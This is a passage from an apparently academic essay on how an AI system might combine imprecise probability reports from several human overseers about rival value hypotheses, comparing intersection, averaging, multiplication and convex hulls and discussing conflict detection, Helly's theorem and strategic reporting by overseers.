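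One good reply to Nau is that the extreme opinions are the ones worth having, provided every report is correct. If autonomy has a probability of at least 0.48, then "at least 0.4" is also true but less informative, and averaging the two would lose information.

### How often the right distribution survives

The conjunction rule assumes that there is one right distribution and that every report allows it. If so, the intersection contains it, and narrowing the set removes only wrong distributions. But one mistaken report is enough to exclude the right distribution, and the system may not detect the error. Suppose the right distribution is (0.35, 0.4, 0.25). Two of the three overseers' reports allow it, but the third overseer said a ≥ 0.4, which is off by 0.05. The intersection is the same small triangle as before, with no sign of the error. Yet at the right distribution, Act 1 is worth 4.5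 and Act 2 is worth 5.95, both outside the ranges the system calculated.

How likely is this? Gasparin and Ramdas (2024), in *Merging uncertainty sets via majority vote*, give the relevant calculation for statistical estimates in general. Let there be K sets, each of which contains the target with a probability of at least 1 − ε. The probability that at least one of them misses the target is no more than the sum of their separate probabilities of missing it, which is at most Kε. So the intersection contains the target with a probability of at least 1 − Kε, a bound known as the Bonferroni inequality. If the errors are independent and each set misses with a probability of exactly ε, the probability is (1 − ε) multiplied by itself K times. With ε = 0.05, this gives:

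| Number of reports | Guaranteed probability that all allow the right distribution | Probability if errors are independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.006 |

With ten overseers who are each right 95% of the time, the system can count on only a 50% chance that all of them are right. The worst case occurs when no two overseers are wrong together, because their errors then spoil as many intersections as possible. In the best case they all make the same mistakes, and the probability stays at 95% however many overseers there are. The conjunction rule therefore does worse when overseers have different blind spots than when they share them, which is awkward because people usually consult a varied group to avoid shared blind spots.

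Overseers could compensate by making more cautious statements. To guarantee that the intersection is right with probability at least 0.95, ten overseers would each need to be right with probability 0.995, and a hundred would each need 0.9995. But more cautious statements allow larger sets, so the intersection loses some of the precision that made intersecting attractive. Gasparin and Ramdas consider the guarantee uninformative when there are many sets, and develop a voting rule as an alternative.

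It is also unclear where a figure like 0.95 would come from. Some machine learning methods supply one by calibrating their credal sets on earlier examples. *Conformalized Credal Regions for Classification with Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2024), for instance, constructs credal sets with a coverage guarantee for classification problems where the correct label is in doubt. But nobody has earlier questions about human values for which the right distribution is known, so an overseer's 95% would be a guess.

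### What the right distribution could be

De Cooman and Troffaes developed their results for a set of engineering problems. In some of these, several sources each give an interval for the same unknown parameter. The parameter has an actual value, and a source is right if its interval contains that value. For human values, the obvious counterpart to the parameter's actual value is the distribution that gives the true hypothesis a probability of 1, which would be (1, 0, 0) if autonomy is right.

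The assumption can't mean this, because the overseer who reported w ≥ 0.3 has excluded (1, 0, 0), and any two of the three reports together exclude all three corners. The overseers were saying how uncertain it is reasonable to be, not claiming to know the answer. So "right" has to mean something like "well judged", and we then need to know by whose standard.

#### The judgement of a well-informed observer

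One standard is the judgement of someone who had all the available evidence about what people value and weighed it properly. Troffaes similarly imagines a "representative" expert in his general model, whose opinions the modeller tries to infer from those of the actual experts.

He allows this representative expert to be imprecise, so the assumption becomes that every report contains the observer's whole credal set. An overseer can violate this just by being too precise. If the observer would put autonomy between 0.4 and 0.5 and an overseer says between 0.42 and 0.45, the two don't contradict each other, but the intersection loses most of the observer's range. But this version fits better with Levi's view that no member of a credal set is the hidden correct one.

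Troffaes admits that nobody can, in general, observe the representative expert, and says his model, stated this way, "belongs to the realm of fantasy". He then gives degrees of trust a practical meaning, as limits on how often the modeller acts on combinations of opinions that include a given expert's. Under the conjunction rule, the modeller always acts on everyone's opinions together. This clarifies what a system commits to when it fully trusts its overseers, but it doesn't establish whether they deserve that trust.

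Intersecting the reports can also fail because the observer has everyone's evidence, while each overseer has only their own. Suppose that only autonomy and welfare are possible and that they start out equally probable. Two overseers each find a piece of evidence that is twice as likely if autonomy is right, and the two pieces are independent given either hypothesis. Each overseer correctly arrives at a probability of 2/3 for autonomy and reports a range of 0.6 to 0.7. The observer, who has both pieces of evidence, would put the odds of autonomy at four to one, a probability of 0.8. The intersection, 0.6 to 0.7, excludes this answer even though neither overseer made a mistake. To be safe, overseers would have to make their ranges wide enough to allow for evidence they haven't seen.

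#### The overseers' own view after reflection

The standard could instead be what the overseers themselves would think after reflection, since reflection gives people a chance to find out that they were wrong. Alignment research discusses reflection mechanisms for a related reason. *Reflection mechanisms as an alignment target*, which reports a survey, raises the worry that even a technically successful system could lock in people's current values.

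This standard requires the overseers to converge, though it needs no outside observer. Suppose that after reflection one overseer would put the probability of autonomy at 0.45 and another at 0.6. Today they report ranges of 0.4 to 0.65 and 0.5 to 0.7, so each range includes the view its overseer would eventually reach. The intersection, 0.5 to 0.65, contains the second overseer's considered view but excludes the first's, even though both gave good reports.

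The system could ask overseers a harder question, such as which bounds they would expect to keep after hearing everyone else's reasons. Their bounds would presumably be wider, so the intersection would be more likely to contain the right distribution. But if people's considered views differ, there is no single right distribution for it to contain, however the question is worded.

#### No right distribution at all

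Nau observes that the usual Bayesian definition makes all subjective probabilities purely personal, and that standard theory therefore offers little support for combining them. Some writing on AI alignment, such as the forum essay *Value learning in the absence of ground truth*, also takes seriously the possibility that there are no correct values to discover. If there is no right distribution, the percentages in the table above have no meaning, because the intersection has nothing to contain or miss.

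The conjunction rule could still have a use. Walley (1996), in *Measures of uncertainty in expert systems*, argues that when a computer system combines judgements from several sources, the uncertainty it measures can become the user's. The system works out what follows from all the judgements together, and a user who accepts all of them should accept the conclusions. Walley adds that the system should be able to justify its assessments and change some of them if the user asks. On this account, the intersection requires somebody who has looked at the reports and is willing to stand by them, but it does not require a right distribution.

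An AI system that acts by itself may have no such user. Whoever chose the overseers and the rule has in effect accepted every report in advance, without seeing any of them. To recover some of what Walley had in mind, the system could tell people, before it acts, which report settled the decision. With the hundred overseers, it would tell people that the choice of Act 1 depends on one overseer's report of 0.48.

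Intersecting the reports can also be defended as a procedure for something other than finding the truth. Bradley's *Aggregation* includes among the possible purposes of combining opinions roughly summarising people's views and reaching a compromise. An intersection is a poor summary, since a report counts the same whether one person or ninety-nine people submit it. It is more plausible as a compromise, because every overseer can veto any distribution. But the vetoes apply to distributions, and people care about acts. By vetoing every distribution with a probability of autonomy below 0.48, the hundredth overseer secured Act 1, although the other ninety-nine reports had left Act 2 open.

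## Why intersect the reports instead of averaging, multiplying or uniting them?

Instead of intersecting the reports, a system could average them or multiply them as separate pieces of evidence. It could also take their convex hull, which contains every distribution that at least one overseer allows, along with all mixtures of these. Taking the convex hull is also called the unanimity rule, because the system then pays a price for a reward only if every overseer would pay it. Under intersection, also called the conjunction rule, it is enough that one overseer would pay it.

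### The same reports under four operations

Suppose one overseer puts the probability of autonomy between 0.6 and 0.8, and another puts it between 0.7 and 0.9. In a second case, both overseers say exactly 0.8.

| Operation | Reports of 0.6–0.8 and 0.7–0.9 | Two reports of exactly 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Intersection | 0.7 to 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Averaging the endpoints | 0.65 to 0.85 | 0.8 |
| Convex hull | 0.6 to 0.9 | 0.8 |
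| Multiplying independent evidence | about 0.78 to 0.97 | about 0.94 |

The last row assumes that both overseers started from a probability of 0.5 and then found different evidence. A probability of 0.8 means odds of four to one, so each overseer's evidence must be four times as likely if autonomy is right as if it is wrong. Two independent pieces of evidence that strong give odds of sixteen to one, a probability of 16/17, or about 0.94. For the ranges, the lower ends give odds of 1.5 × 7/3 = 3.5 to one, and the upper ends give 4 × 9 = 36 to one.

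Intersection halves the width of the first pair of reports by removing values that one of the overseers ruled out. The second overseer ruled out 0.6 to 0.7, and the first ruled out 0.8 to 0.9. Intersection does not accumulate evidence, so when both overseers say 0.8, the result stays at 0.8 however strong their separate evidence is, because neither rules out a value that the other allows. Averaging and the convex hull have the same limitation.

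### Multiplying requires a starting point and separate evidence

The general formula for two overseers who started from the same prior (the probability before either found any evidence) is:

combined odds = prior odds × (first overseer's odds ÷ prior odds) × (second overseer's odds ÷ prior odds)

The answer depends heavily on the prior. If both overseers started at 0.2 and now say 0.8, each has found strong evidence for autonomy, and the combined probability is about 0.98. If they started at 0.8, neither has learnt anything and it stays at 0.8. If they started at 0.9, each has found evidence against autonomy, and the combined probability falls to 0.64. So the same two reports can justify probabilities as different as 0.98 and 0.64, and a system that sees only the reports can't tell which is right. Asking overseers for their priors would rarely help, because few people have a clear view of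 what they believed about human values before they had any evidence.

Multiplying also requires the overseers' evidence to be separate. If both got to 0.8 by reading the same article, the right answer is 0.8, and multiplying counts the article twice. *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) therefore distinguishes multiplication from geometric pooling, which multiplies n people's probabilities, takes the nth root, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Two reports of 0.8 pooled this way stay at 0.8. According to Stewart and Ojea Quintana, Dietrich and List recommend geometric pooling for people who share their information and multiplication for people whose information is partly private.

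The philosopher David Christensen describes a doctor who is 97% confident that a dose is right and an equally qualified colleague who is 96% confident. According to *Opinion Pooling* (Elkin and Pettigrew, 2025), Christensen holds that the colleague's answer should make the doctor more confident, even though it is lower than her own. In *Resolving Peer Disagreements Through Imprecise Probabilities*, Elkin and Wheeler call this the wrong way to treat an epistemic peer, meaning someone with the same evidence, expertise and powers of reasoning. The colleague considers an error slightly more likely than the doctor does, so Elkin and Wheeler see no reason for her to conclude that it is less likely than she thought.

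Much of this dispute is about whether the doctors saw the same evidence. If they had looked at different test results and started from an even chance, multiplying would give about 99.9%. If they looked at the same chart, the colleague's answer might still reassure the doctor that she hadn't made a mistake. How much it should reassure her depends on how often two such doctors make the same mistake, which can't be worked out from the numbers 96 and 97.

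### Averaging tolerates mistakes but dilutes what people know

Linear pooling means taking a weighted average of people's probabilities. Elkin and Pettigrew imagine three epidemiologists who put the chance of eradicating polio by 2030 at 20%, 60% and 70%. With equal weights, the group's figure is 50%. If the third works on something other than polio, we might give her a weight of 1/5 and the others 2/5 each, which lowers the figure to 46%. For ranges, the system averages the lower ends and the upper ends separately. Weighting answers Nau's complaint that intersection can't give better-informed people more influence, although somebody has to choose the weights. *Elicit and Weigh* (2025) proposes a voting-based method for setting them, which improved the combined opinions in its simulations.

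There is also a good accuracy argument for averaging. *Aggregating agents with opinions about different propositions* (Pettigrew 2022) uses a theorem which implies that, under the Brier score, an equal average of differing forecasts always gets a lower penalty than the forecasters get on average. Take forecasts of 0.6 and 0.9 for autonomy. If autonomy is right, the penalties are 0.16 and 0.01, or 0.085 on average, while the averaged forecast of 0.75 gets 0.0625. If autonomy is wrong, the forecasters average 0.585 and the averaged forecast gets 0.5625. The advantage is the same either way, so nobody has to find out which hypothesis is right. This makes it one of the few accuracy arguments that carry over to human values without trouble. However, the averaged forecast can still get a higher penalty than the better forecaster, as it does here compared with the forecast of 0.9 if autonomy is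 right, and with the forecast of 0.6, which gets 0.36, if autonomy is wrong.

Averaging weakens statements that nobody disputes. The three overseers in the previous section gave minimums of 0.4 for autonomy, 0.3 for welfare and 0.2 for fairness. Averaging their sets lowers these to about 0.13, 0.1 and 0.07, because an overseer who says nothing about a hypothesis is treated as giving it a minimum of 0. The averaged set covers 49% of the triangle, compared with 1% for the intersection, and the value of Act 1 can be anywhere from 1.6 to 8.6.

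Averaging can also make two events dependent when everyone believes they are independent. Elkin and Wheeler describe two meteorologists who are both sure that a biased coin has nothing to do with the weather. One puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 0.4 and the chance that the coin lands heads today at 0.2. The other puts them at 0.55 and 0.6. The average of their distributions puts the chance of rain at 0.475, but at about 0.51 if the coin lands heads. If they adopted it, they would have a reason to pay to see the coin before forecasting rain, even though both are sure it is irrelevant.

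### The convex hull as common ground

Levi's 1985 paper distinguishes consensus at the end of an inquiry, when the evidence has settled people's dispute, from consensus at the start, which is the common ground they begin from. If people have plain beliefs instead of probabilities, they can find common ground by keeping the beliefs they all share and suspending judgement on the rest, so that no one's view is ruled out before the inquiry starts.

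Stewart and Ojea Quintana apply this to probabilities. Suspending judgement between two distributions means keeping both available for making decisions, so common ground has to include every distribution that some member of the group holds. They use the convex hull, which adds mixtures of these distributions as possible compromises. If one person says 0.6 and another says 0.8, the average of 0.7 would not be common ground in this sense. Neither person believes it and no evidence has led them to it, so it is more like the outcome of a vote or a bargain.

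They also test the convex hull against requirements that statisticians and philosophers have proposed for combining exact distributions. Five of them matter most here:

- Unanimity: if everyone reports the same distribution, the combined opinion is that distribution.
- Separate hypotheses: the combined probability of a hypothesis depends only on the probabilities that people gave to that hypothesis.
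- Shared learning: it makes no difference whether people combine their opinions before or after they all learn the same fact.
- Individual learning: it makes no difference whether one person learns a fact before the opinions are combined or the whole group learns it afterwards.
- Irrelevance: if everyone thinks one event has no bearing on another, learning about the first leaves the combined opinion about the second unchanged.

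| Requirement | Averaging | Multiplying | Convex hull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | Yes | No | Yes |
| Separate hypotheses | Yes | No | Yes |
| Shared learning | No | Yes | Yes |
| Individual learning | No | Yes | No |
| Irrelevance | No | No | Yes |

With at least three exclusive hypotheses, weighted averages are the only rules that treat hypotheses separately and output a single distribution. Unless they give one person all the weight, they violate each of the shared learning and irrelevance requirements in some cases. The convex hull avoids this problem because its output is a set. In the weather example, the hull contains mixtures that make the coin and the rain correlated, but the range for the probability of rain is 0.4 to 0.55 both before and after the coin lands heads.

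Stewart and Ojea Quintana show that a plain list of everyone's distributions, with no mixtures added, meets the same requirements as the hull, and that every distribution on the list keeps the two events independent. So a rule can do well on these tests without combining the reports much. They concede that their approach in a sense declines to aggregate, but they see no theoretical reason why aggregating must mean averaging.

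They regard the failure on individual learning as an advantage, because evidence that only one person has is not common ground. That makes sense for a group about to start an inquiry together. But they also distinguish finding consensus among opinions from treating the opinions as evidence, and an AI system with overseers is treating them as evidence. If one overseer has learnt something important about what people value, the system should learn it too. For someone outside the group who treats opinions as evidence, they recommend updating on how likely each person was to report what they did under each hypothesis. Multiplying the reports is a simple case of this updating, and neither the hull nor the intersection can replace it.

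#### Peers who disagree

Elkin and Wheeler reach a similar range by considering buying and selling prices. The first meteorologist would pay up to 40 cents for a contract that pays €1 if it rains, and the second would pay up to 55. The second learns that a peer considers anything above 40 cents too expensive, so she should lower her buying price to 40. The first learns that a peer would refuse to sell for less than 55 cents, so he should raise his selling price to 55. Both end up with a range of 0.4 to 0.55. Elkin and Wheeler allow the set of distributions behind this range to be convex but don't require it, because the mixtures that convexity adds link the coin to the rain.

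One could object that the second meteorologist's willingness to pay 55 cents is also a sign that the first is turning down a bargain. The argument works only if avoiding a bad deal matters more than getting a good one. That is a reasonable priority for a system that could do serious harm, but it reflects an attitude to risk and doesn't follow from the two meteorologists being peers.

#### When nobody disagrees

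In the earlier example with three overseers, taking the convex hull discards all the information in their reports, even though the reports are consistent. The set a ≥ 0.4 includes the corner where autonomy is certain, w ≥ 0.3 includes the corner where welfare is certain, and f ≥ 0.2 includes the corner where fairness is certain. A convex set that contains all three corners contains the whole triangle, so the hull is the vacuous set.

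A wide set can mean two things. The overseer who spoke about welfare may have no opinion about autonomy, or she may have thought about it and concluded that nobody should rule anything out. Intersection treats her set as a lack of opinion, so the others' reports can narrow the range on autonomy. The convex hull treats it as a considered conclusion, so her set removes the restrictions the others reported. This ambiguity doesn't arise when each person reports a single complete distribution, the case Stewart and Ojea Quintana analyse. They suggest taking the convex hull of several sets as a natural extension, but leave studying it to later work.

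Large groups make the problem worse, since adding a report can widen the hull but never narrow it. Bauer and Karge's *Multi-Agent Opinion Pooling by Voting for Bins* simulated groups of up to 5,000 agents who each gave a range for the probability of an event. It scored the combined range equally on whether it contained the right probability and on how narrow it was, so the useless range from 0 to 1 scores 0.5. The convex hull did quite well in small groups but scored around 0.5 in large ones, where averaging did much better. The paper did not test intersection. Its agents were also designed to give ranges that tended to centre on the right probability, which favours averaging, and no one knows whether overseers' judgements about values do the same.

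### Overseers who answer different questions

The three overseers stated opinions about different things, which is a common problem. Pettigrew points out that people usually do this unless somebody gives them all the same questionnaire. For example, one climate scientist may give a probability that the sea rises by at least 60 cm by 2100, while another gives separate probabilities for rises of 60 to 80 cm, 80 to 100 cm and more than 100 cm.

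Averaging can go wrong when an overseer leaves out a value. To put one of his examples in terms of values, suppose one overseer gives autonomy 0.1, welfare 0.4 and fairness 0.5, and another gives autonomy 0.2 and welfare 0.6 but doesn't mention fairness. Averaging the available numbers gives 0.15, 0.5 and 0.5, which add up to 1.15. Dividing each by 1.15 makes the total 1 and gives about 0.13, 0.43 and 0.43. But the second overseer's answers already imply 0.2 for fairness, and including that number would have given averages of 0.15, 0.5 and 0.35.

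Pettigrew concludes that if someone's answers leave only one possible value for each missing probability, a good rule should give the same result after those values are filled in. He calls this Extension Invariance. Any rule that works on credal sets satisfies it, because a report and its completed version allow the same distributions.

Often the answers don't determine the missing values. He then completes each person's report with the highest-entropy distribution that fits their answers, meaning the one that spreads probability as evenly as those answers allow, and averages the completed reports. If one person gives autonomy 0.8 and another gives welfare 0.8, the completed reports are (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.8, 0.1), and the average is (0.45, 0.45, 0.1). Intersection would leave no distribution, because the two probabilities of 0.8 add up to more than 1.

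His proposal is meant for attributing a single opinion to a group, such as a company board whose liability a court has to assess. It is less suitable for preserving what overseers know. If we apply it to the three overseers' minimums, the first becomes (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) and the other two become (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), since equal probabilities already satisfy what they said. The average gives autonomy about 0.36, which is below the first overseer's minimum of 0.4. The other two never questioned that minimum, but the method assigns them probabilities they didn't state and averages those with hers.

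Intersecting the reports doesn't require inventing opinions for overseers who left a hypothesis out. The omission adds no constraint, and other reports can still narrow that hypothesis's range. For example, if one report sets a minimum of 0.3 for welfare and another sets a minimum of 0.2 for fairness, autonomy can have a probability of at most 0.5, even though neither report alone caps it below 0.7. This violates the requirement to treat hypotheses separately, but that requirement doesn't suit rival value hypotheses, because their probabilities must add up to 1. Elkin and Pettigrew motivate it with a coin toss and the average global temperature, which are unrelated.

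One danger is that people sometimes revise their opinions when they become aware of a new possibility, as Pettigrew notes. For example, someone who has split their confidence between rain and sun may change their mind when they remember that it could be misty. Similarly, an overseer who gave autonomy at least 0.4 while thinking only about autonomy and welfare might lower that figure once somebody mentioned fairness. The system should therefore show every overseer the full list of hypotheses, even if it asks each about only one.

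### Which operation fits which situation

Intersection is the natural choice if overseers have studied the same evidence and state only bounds that they can defend. It preserves an implication that only one overseer may have noticed, and it counts a reason only once even if several overseers repeat it. Averaging is safer if their judgements are noisy. If one of ten equally weighted overseers gives a figure that is off by 0.2, the average moves by only 0.02, but the same mistake could remove the right distribution from the intersection.

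Multiplying the reports is appropriate when overseers have independent evidence. It would be better still to ask them about the evidence itself, for example how much more likely their observations would be if autonomy were right. An answer of "four times" can be used directly in the calculation, without anyone having to reconstruct a prior.

Sometimes overseers agree about the evidence but differ because they care about different things. They need not have made any mistakes, so averaging has no errors to cancel and multiplying has no hidden evidence to combine. Intersecting their reports would let each overseer veto the others' views. Taking the convex hull of the reports is the most neutral option, provided that the system applies it only to questions that all the overseers considered. The hull is also a possible fallback when reports conflict. Averaging could still serve as a political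 compromise, but somebody would have to justify the weights.

A system can intersect reports within groups and then take the convex hull of the results. Suppose two overseers who share an outlook put autonomy at 0.6 to 0.8 and 0.7 to 0.9, while two with a different outlook put it at 0.2 to 0.4 and 0.3 to 0.5. Intersecting all four reports leaves nothing, and their convex hull runs from 0.2 to 0.9. Intersecting within each pair gives 0.7 to 0.8 and 0.3 to 0.4, and the hull of those two results runs from 0.3 to 0.8. This method requires information about which overseers share an outlook, which these four ranges alone don't provide.

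## How do reports come to be jointly inconsistent, and how is this detected?

Some conflicts between reports are obvious, as when one overseer puts the probability of autonomy above 0.6 and another puts it below 0.5. But reports can also be jointly inconsistent when every pair of them is compatible. In the running example, one overseer said that autonomy has a probability of at least 0.4, another that welfare has at least 0.3, and another that fairness has at least 0.2. If the fairness overseer had said at least 0.4 instead, the three minimums would add up to 1.1. No distribution would satisfy all three reports, so their intersection would be empty.

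Any two of these overseers could still agree. The distribution (0.6, 0.4, 0) meets the minimums for autonomy and welfare, (0.5, 0, 0.5) meets those for autonomy and fairness, and (0, 0.5, 0.5) meets those for welfare and fairness.

### The sure loss behind every conflict

A system that trusts all three overseers will buy at any of their prices. It buys one ticket on each hypothesis, paying 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.4 = 1.1. Exactly one hypothesis is right, so only one ticket pays 1, and the system loses 0.1 whatever people value. It loses because it adopts all the overseers' prices at once, whereas no single overseer would have bought all three tickets.

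The same conflict also lets someone arrange a bet among the overseers. This person could sell the autonomy ticket for 0.37, the welfare ticket for 0.27 and the fairness ticket for 0.36, each to the overseer who reported on that value. Together the overseers pay exactly 1 and win exactly 1, so their combined gain is zero. Yet each overseer expects to gain at least 0.03 under every distribution in their own set.

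*Common Priors and Separation of Convex Sets* (Samet, 1998) proves that such bets exist exactly when no distribution belongs to every set. If some distribution did belong to every set, each bet would have a positive expected value under it, and so would their sum. That is impossible because the bets sum to zero under every hypothesis.

If the sets in two reports don't overlap, a straight line (or a hyperplane, with more hypotheses) fits between them. It corresponds to a reward and a price at which one overseer would gladly buy the reward and the other would gladly sell it.

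With three reports, Samet works in a larger space whose points are lists of three distributions. One set contains every list whose first distribution comes from the first report, second from the second and third from the third. The other contains every list that repeats a single distribution, (p, p, p). If no distribution satisfies all the reports, these two sets don't overlap, so a hyperplane separates them. The hyperplane gives one reward for each overseer. The rewards' expected values add up to more than zero for every list in the first set and less than zero for every list in the second. Since p could make any hypothesis certain, the rewards add up to less than zero under every hypothesis. Raising some payoffs brings the total to exactly zero, and fixed payments between the overseers then give each of them a bet they expect to win. The same argument works for any number of reports.

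Samet studies economic agents, as does *Sharing Beliefs* (Billot, Chateauneuf and colleagues, 1999), which considers traders who judge each option by its lowest expected utility across a set of distributions. Under its assumptions, such traders can all benefit from betting against each other exactly when their sets have no distribution in common. Traders whose sets differ but overlap are in a "grey area", where they don't fully agree but don't disagree enough to bet. The paper also describes the gap between the sets geometrically. In the overseer example, the lines a = 0.37, w = 0.27 and f = 0.36 meet at the point (0.37, 0.27, 0.36), and each overseer's set lies entirely on the far side of one of them.

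Both proofs rely only on the shape of the sets and don't require anyone to be able to settle the bets, so they apply to hypotheses about values as well as to hypotheses about the weather.

### Finding the reports that conflict

A conflict between overseers, like a contradiction within a single report, lets the price in the linear program rise without limit. To identify the overseers involved, the system can search for nonnegative quantities of deals that together lose at least 1 under every hypothesis. The overseers whose deals have positive quantities form a conflicting group. Here, ten tickets of each kind cost 11 and pay 10. If a hundred other overseers had reported compatible views, these thirty tickets could still be a solution, with a quantity of zero for everyone else's deals.

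This is most useful when people have made statements about different things. Troffaes gives an example with three experts on the energy of a hydrogen atom, which can be in any of twenty states. The first says that the eight lowest states have probability at least 0.4. The second says that the fourth state and those above it have probability at most 0.7. The third says that the average energy is at least −0.24 electronvolts. The second expert's statement leaves a probability of at least 0.3 for the three lowest states, whose energies are all below −1.5. The second expert would therefore sell a reward equal to the energy for −0.47, while the third would buy it for −0.25. Anyone who trusts both would buy at −0.25 and sell at −0.47, losing 0.22 each time. The first expert's statement is compatible with either of the others.

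A conflicting group can contain people who aren't needed for the conflict. *Irreducible infeasible subsystems of semidefinite systems* (Kellner, Pfetsch and Theobald, 2018) discusses a theorem by Gleeson and Ryan that characterizes the minimal conflicting groups of constraints, those in which dropping any one constraint would remove the conflict. If we fix the size of the sure loss, the possible solutions form a polyhedron whose corners correspond exactly to these minimal groups. Many solvers return corners, so finding a minimal group takes almost no extra computation.

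However, the theorem counts constraints, not overseers, and one overseer may have stated several. Suppose the fairness overseer adds that autonomy has a probability of at most 0.35. Her report now directly conflicts with the autonomy overseer's. But the three tickets are still a corner, so a solver might return them and include the welfare overseer, who has no part in the direct conflict. The system can check for unneeded overseers by leaving out one at a time and solving again. This yields a group in which every overseer is needed for the conflict, though not necessarily the smallest such group. Kellner and colleagues note that finding the smallest is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

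### Why checking pairs is not enough

*Helly's theorem*, which Eduard Helly found in 1913, limits how large a minimal conflicting group of reports can be. If every d + 1 or fewer sets in a finite family of convex sets in d-dimensional space have a point in common, then the whole family does (Amenta, De Loera and Soberón, 2015, *Helly's Theorem*). The distributions over n value hypotheses fill a space of n − 1 dimensions, because the last probability follows from the others. So if all the reports together conflict, some group of at most n reports already conflicts.

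With two hypotheses, distributions lie on a line, so checking reports in pairs is enough. With three, the system has to check groups of three, as the example shows, and with ten it may need groups of ten. If ten overseers each set a minimum probability of 0.105 for a different hypothesis, the minimums add up to 1.05, so no distribution can meet all ten. But any nine of them add up to only 0.945, so every group of nine would pass the test.

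Reports about probabilities can be jointly inconsistent even when every pair is consistent, because probabilities must add up to 1. A high minimum for autonomy, for example, leaves less for everything else. Amenta and colleagues state that checking pairs is enough for boxes with sides parallel to the axes, in any number of dimensions. Ranges for a patient's age, height and weight form boxes like this, so if several people's ranges conflict, two of them must disagree about the same quantity.

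By Helly's theorem, if a thousand overseers give jointly inconsistent reports about three hypotheses, then the reports of some group of at most three overseers are already inconsistent. Those overseers can meet to discuss that conflict without the others. Other groups may also conflict, so the system has to check again after they settle it.

### Possible causes of a conflict

If there is a right distribution, an empty intersection proves that at least one report excludes it, but not which one. Lowering any one of the three minimums by 0.1 would make the example consistent, and the sure loss involves all three tickets in the same way. Troffaes writes that the person combining the opinions knows that some cannot be trusted, but "does not necessarily know which ones".

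The simplest explanation is a mistake. The fairness overseer may have meant to write 0.2, or may have misremembered a survey, in which case the remedy is to correct her report.

Overseers can also conflict without making any mistakes, because they have different evidence. Suppose exactly one of autonomy and welfare is right, and each starts with probability 0.5. One overseer finds evidence that is four times as likely if autonomy is right, arrives at 0.8 and reports "autonomy, at least 0.75". Another finds independent evidence that is four times as likely if welfare is right and reports "welfare, at least 0.75". Someone with both pieces of evidence would return to 0.5, which both reports exclude. Discarding either report would move the system away from 0.5, which is both where it started and the correct probability given all the evidence. The overseers need to share their evidence and report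 again.

Reports sometimes conflict because the overseers understood the question differently. Suppose one overseer gives autonomy a probability of at most 0.3 and fairness at most 0.1, and another says that Act 1 is at least as good as Act 2. With those probabilities and the system's table of utilities, Act 1 is at least 3.7 units worse, so the reports conflict. But if the second overseer thinks the stakes under autonomy are four times as large as the table shows, Act 1 can be up to 3.5 units better. The two overseers might agree completely about the probabilities. They need a common scale, and new probabilities from either of them wouldn't help.

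The list of hypotheses could also be incomplete. *Reasoning with belief functions over Belnap–Dunn logic*, a 2022 paper, describes a similar ambiguity in the theory of belief functions, which assigns weight to sets of possibilities. When combining sources puts weight on the empty set, the sources may contradict each other, or the true outcome may be missing from the list. In the example, the autonomy overseer may regard human dignity as part of autonomy, while the fairness overseer regards it as part of fairness. If dignity accounts for 0.1 of each of their minimums, listing it separately would lower both to 0.3 and remove the conflict.

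Finally, the overseers may hold different values. They could share all their evidence, agree on the scale and the hypotheses, think for a long time and still disagree. More evidence wouldn't help, and calling one of them mistaken would be taking sides. The question is then whose values the system should count, and how much.

The size of the sure loss is a poor indicator of what caused the inconsistency. A typing error can produce a loss of 0.5, while a deep moral disagreement between cautious people can produce a loss of only 0.02. Hellman's *Almost Common Priors* defines a related measure, from 0 to 1, for players in a game, which limits how much they can all be known to expect from a bet. Like the sure loss, it measures how far apart people are without identifying the cause.

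To find out why the overseers' reports conflict, the system needs more than their probabilities. It could show the overseers one another's evidence, have them restate the question in their own words, and ask what they think is missing from the list. If the conflict remains, different values become a more likely explanation, although a persistent mistake would look much the same.

### More overseers and narrower reports

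Adding a report or narrowing one can create a conflict but never remove one. To get a feeling for how quickly the risk grows, suppose each overseer has a best estimate of the probability of autonomy, equally likely to be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7 and independent of the others' estimates. Each reports a range centred on that estimate. The ranges have a point in common only if the highest and lowest estimates differ by no more than the width of a range. If x is that width divided by 0.4, the probability that K overseers avoid a conflict is Kxᴷ⁻¹ − (K − 1)xᴷ. The probability of a conflict is then:

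| Number of overseers | Ranges 0.3 wide | Ranges 0.2 wide | Ranges 0.1 wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6% | 25% | 56% |
| 3 | 16% | 50% | 84% |
| 5 | 37% | 81% | 98% |
| 10 | 76% | 99% | over 99.9% |

Ten overseers would need ranges about 0.39 wide, nearly the whole spread of their estimates, to have a 95% chance of avoiding conflict. The numbers depend on this invented spread, but any real spread of opinion has a similar effect.

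Exact reports are the extreme case because any two conflict unless they are identical. Bronevich and Rozenberg, in *Proceedings of the 9th International Symposium on Imprecise Probability* (2015), measure conflict among exact reports by taking the lowest probability that anyone gives each possibility and subtracting the sum of these from 1. For reports of (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) and (0.2, 0.4, 0.4), the lowest values are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4, so the conflict is 0.2. Adding a third report of (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) raises it to 0.4, although this report is no further from either of the first two than they are from each other.

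Conflicts are useful because they expose errors. When the fairness overseer said 0.2, an autonomy minimum slightly too high could go unnoticed. Large groups with precise opinions are more likely to discover that something is wrong. But they can only discover errors in different directions, because a mistake that everyone shares never produces a conflict.

### Extreme and strategic reports

A single overseer can eliminate a hypothesis by giving it a probability of zero. Suppose the other overseers have said only that autonomy has a probability of at least 0.4 and welfare at least 0.3. Fairness could then have any probability up to 0.3, so a report that gives it zero eliminates it without causing a conflict. Ordinary Bayesian updating can't restore it, because zero multiplied by anything is zero. If another overseer has already given fairness a minimum of 0.2, the same report leaves the intersection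 empty, because no distribution satisfies both reports.

Less extreme reports can be just as effective if an overseer knows what the others have said. In the earlier example with a hundred overseers, one report of "autonomy, at least 0.48" settled the choice in favour of Act 1. An overseer who wants Act 1 but whose honest minimum is 0.4 could get the same result by exaggerating it to anything from 0.46 to 0.5. Collecting reports in secret makes this harder, because she has to guess how high a minimum she can report before the reports conflict.

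However, overshooting sometimes gets the overseer what she wants. If she prefers delay and the system asks again whenever reports conflict, she can guarantee a delay by reporting a minimum of 0.9. How the system handles conflicts therefore affects what people report.

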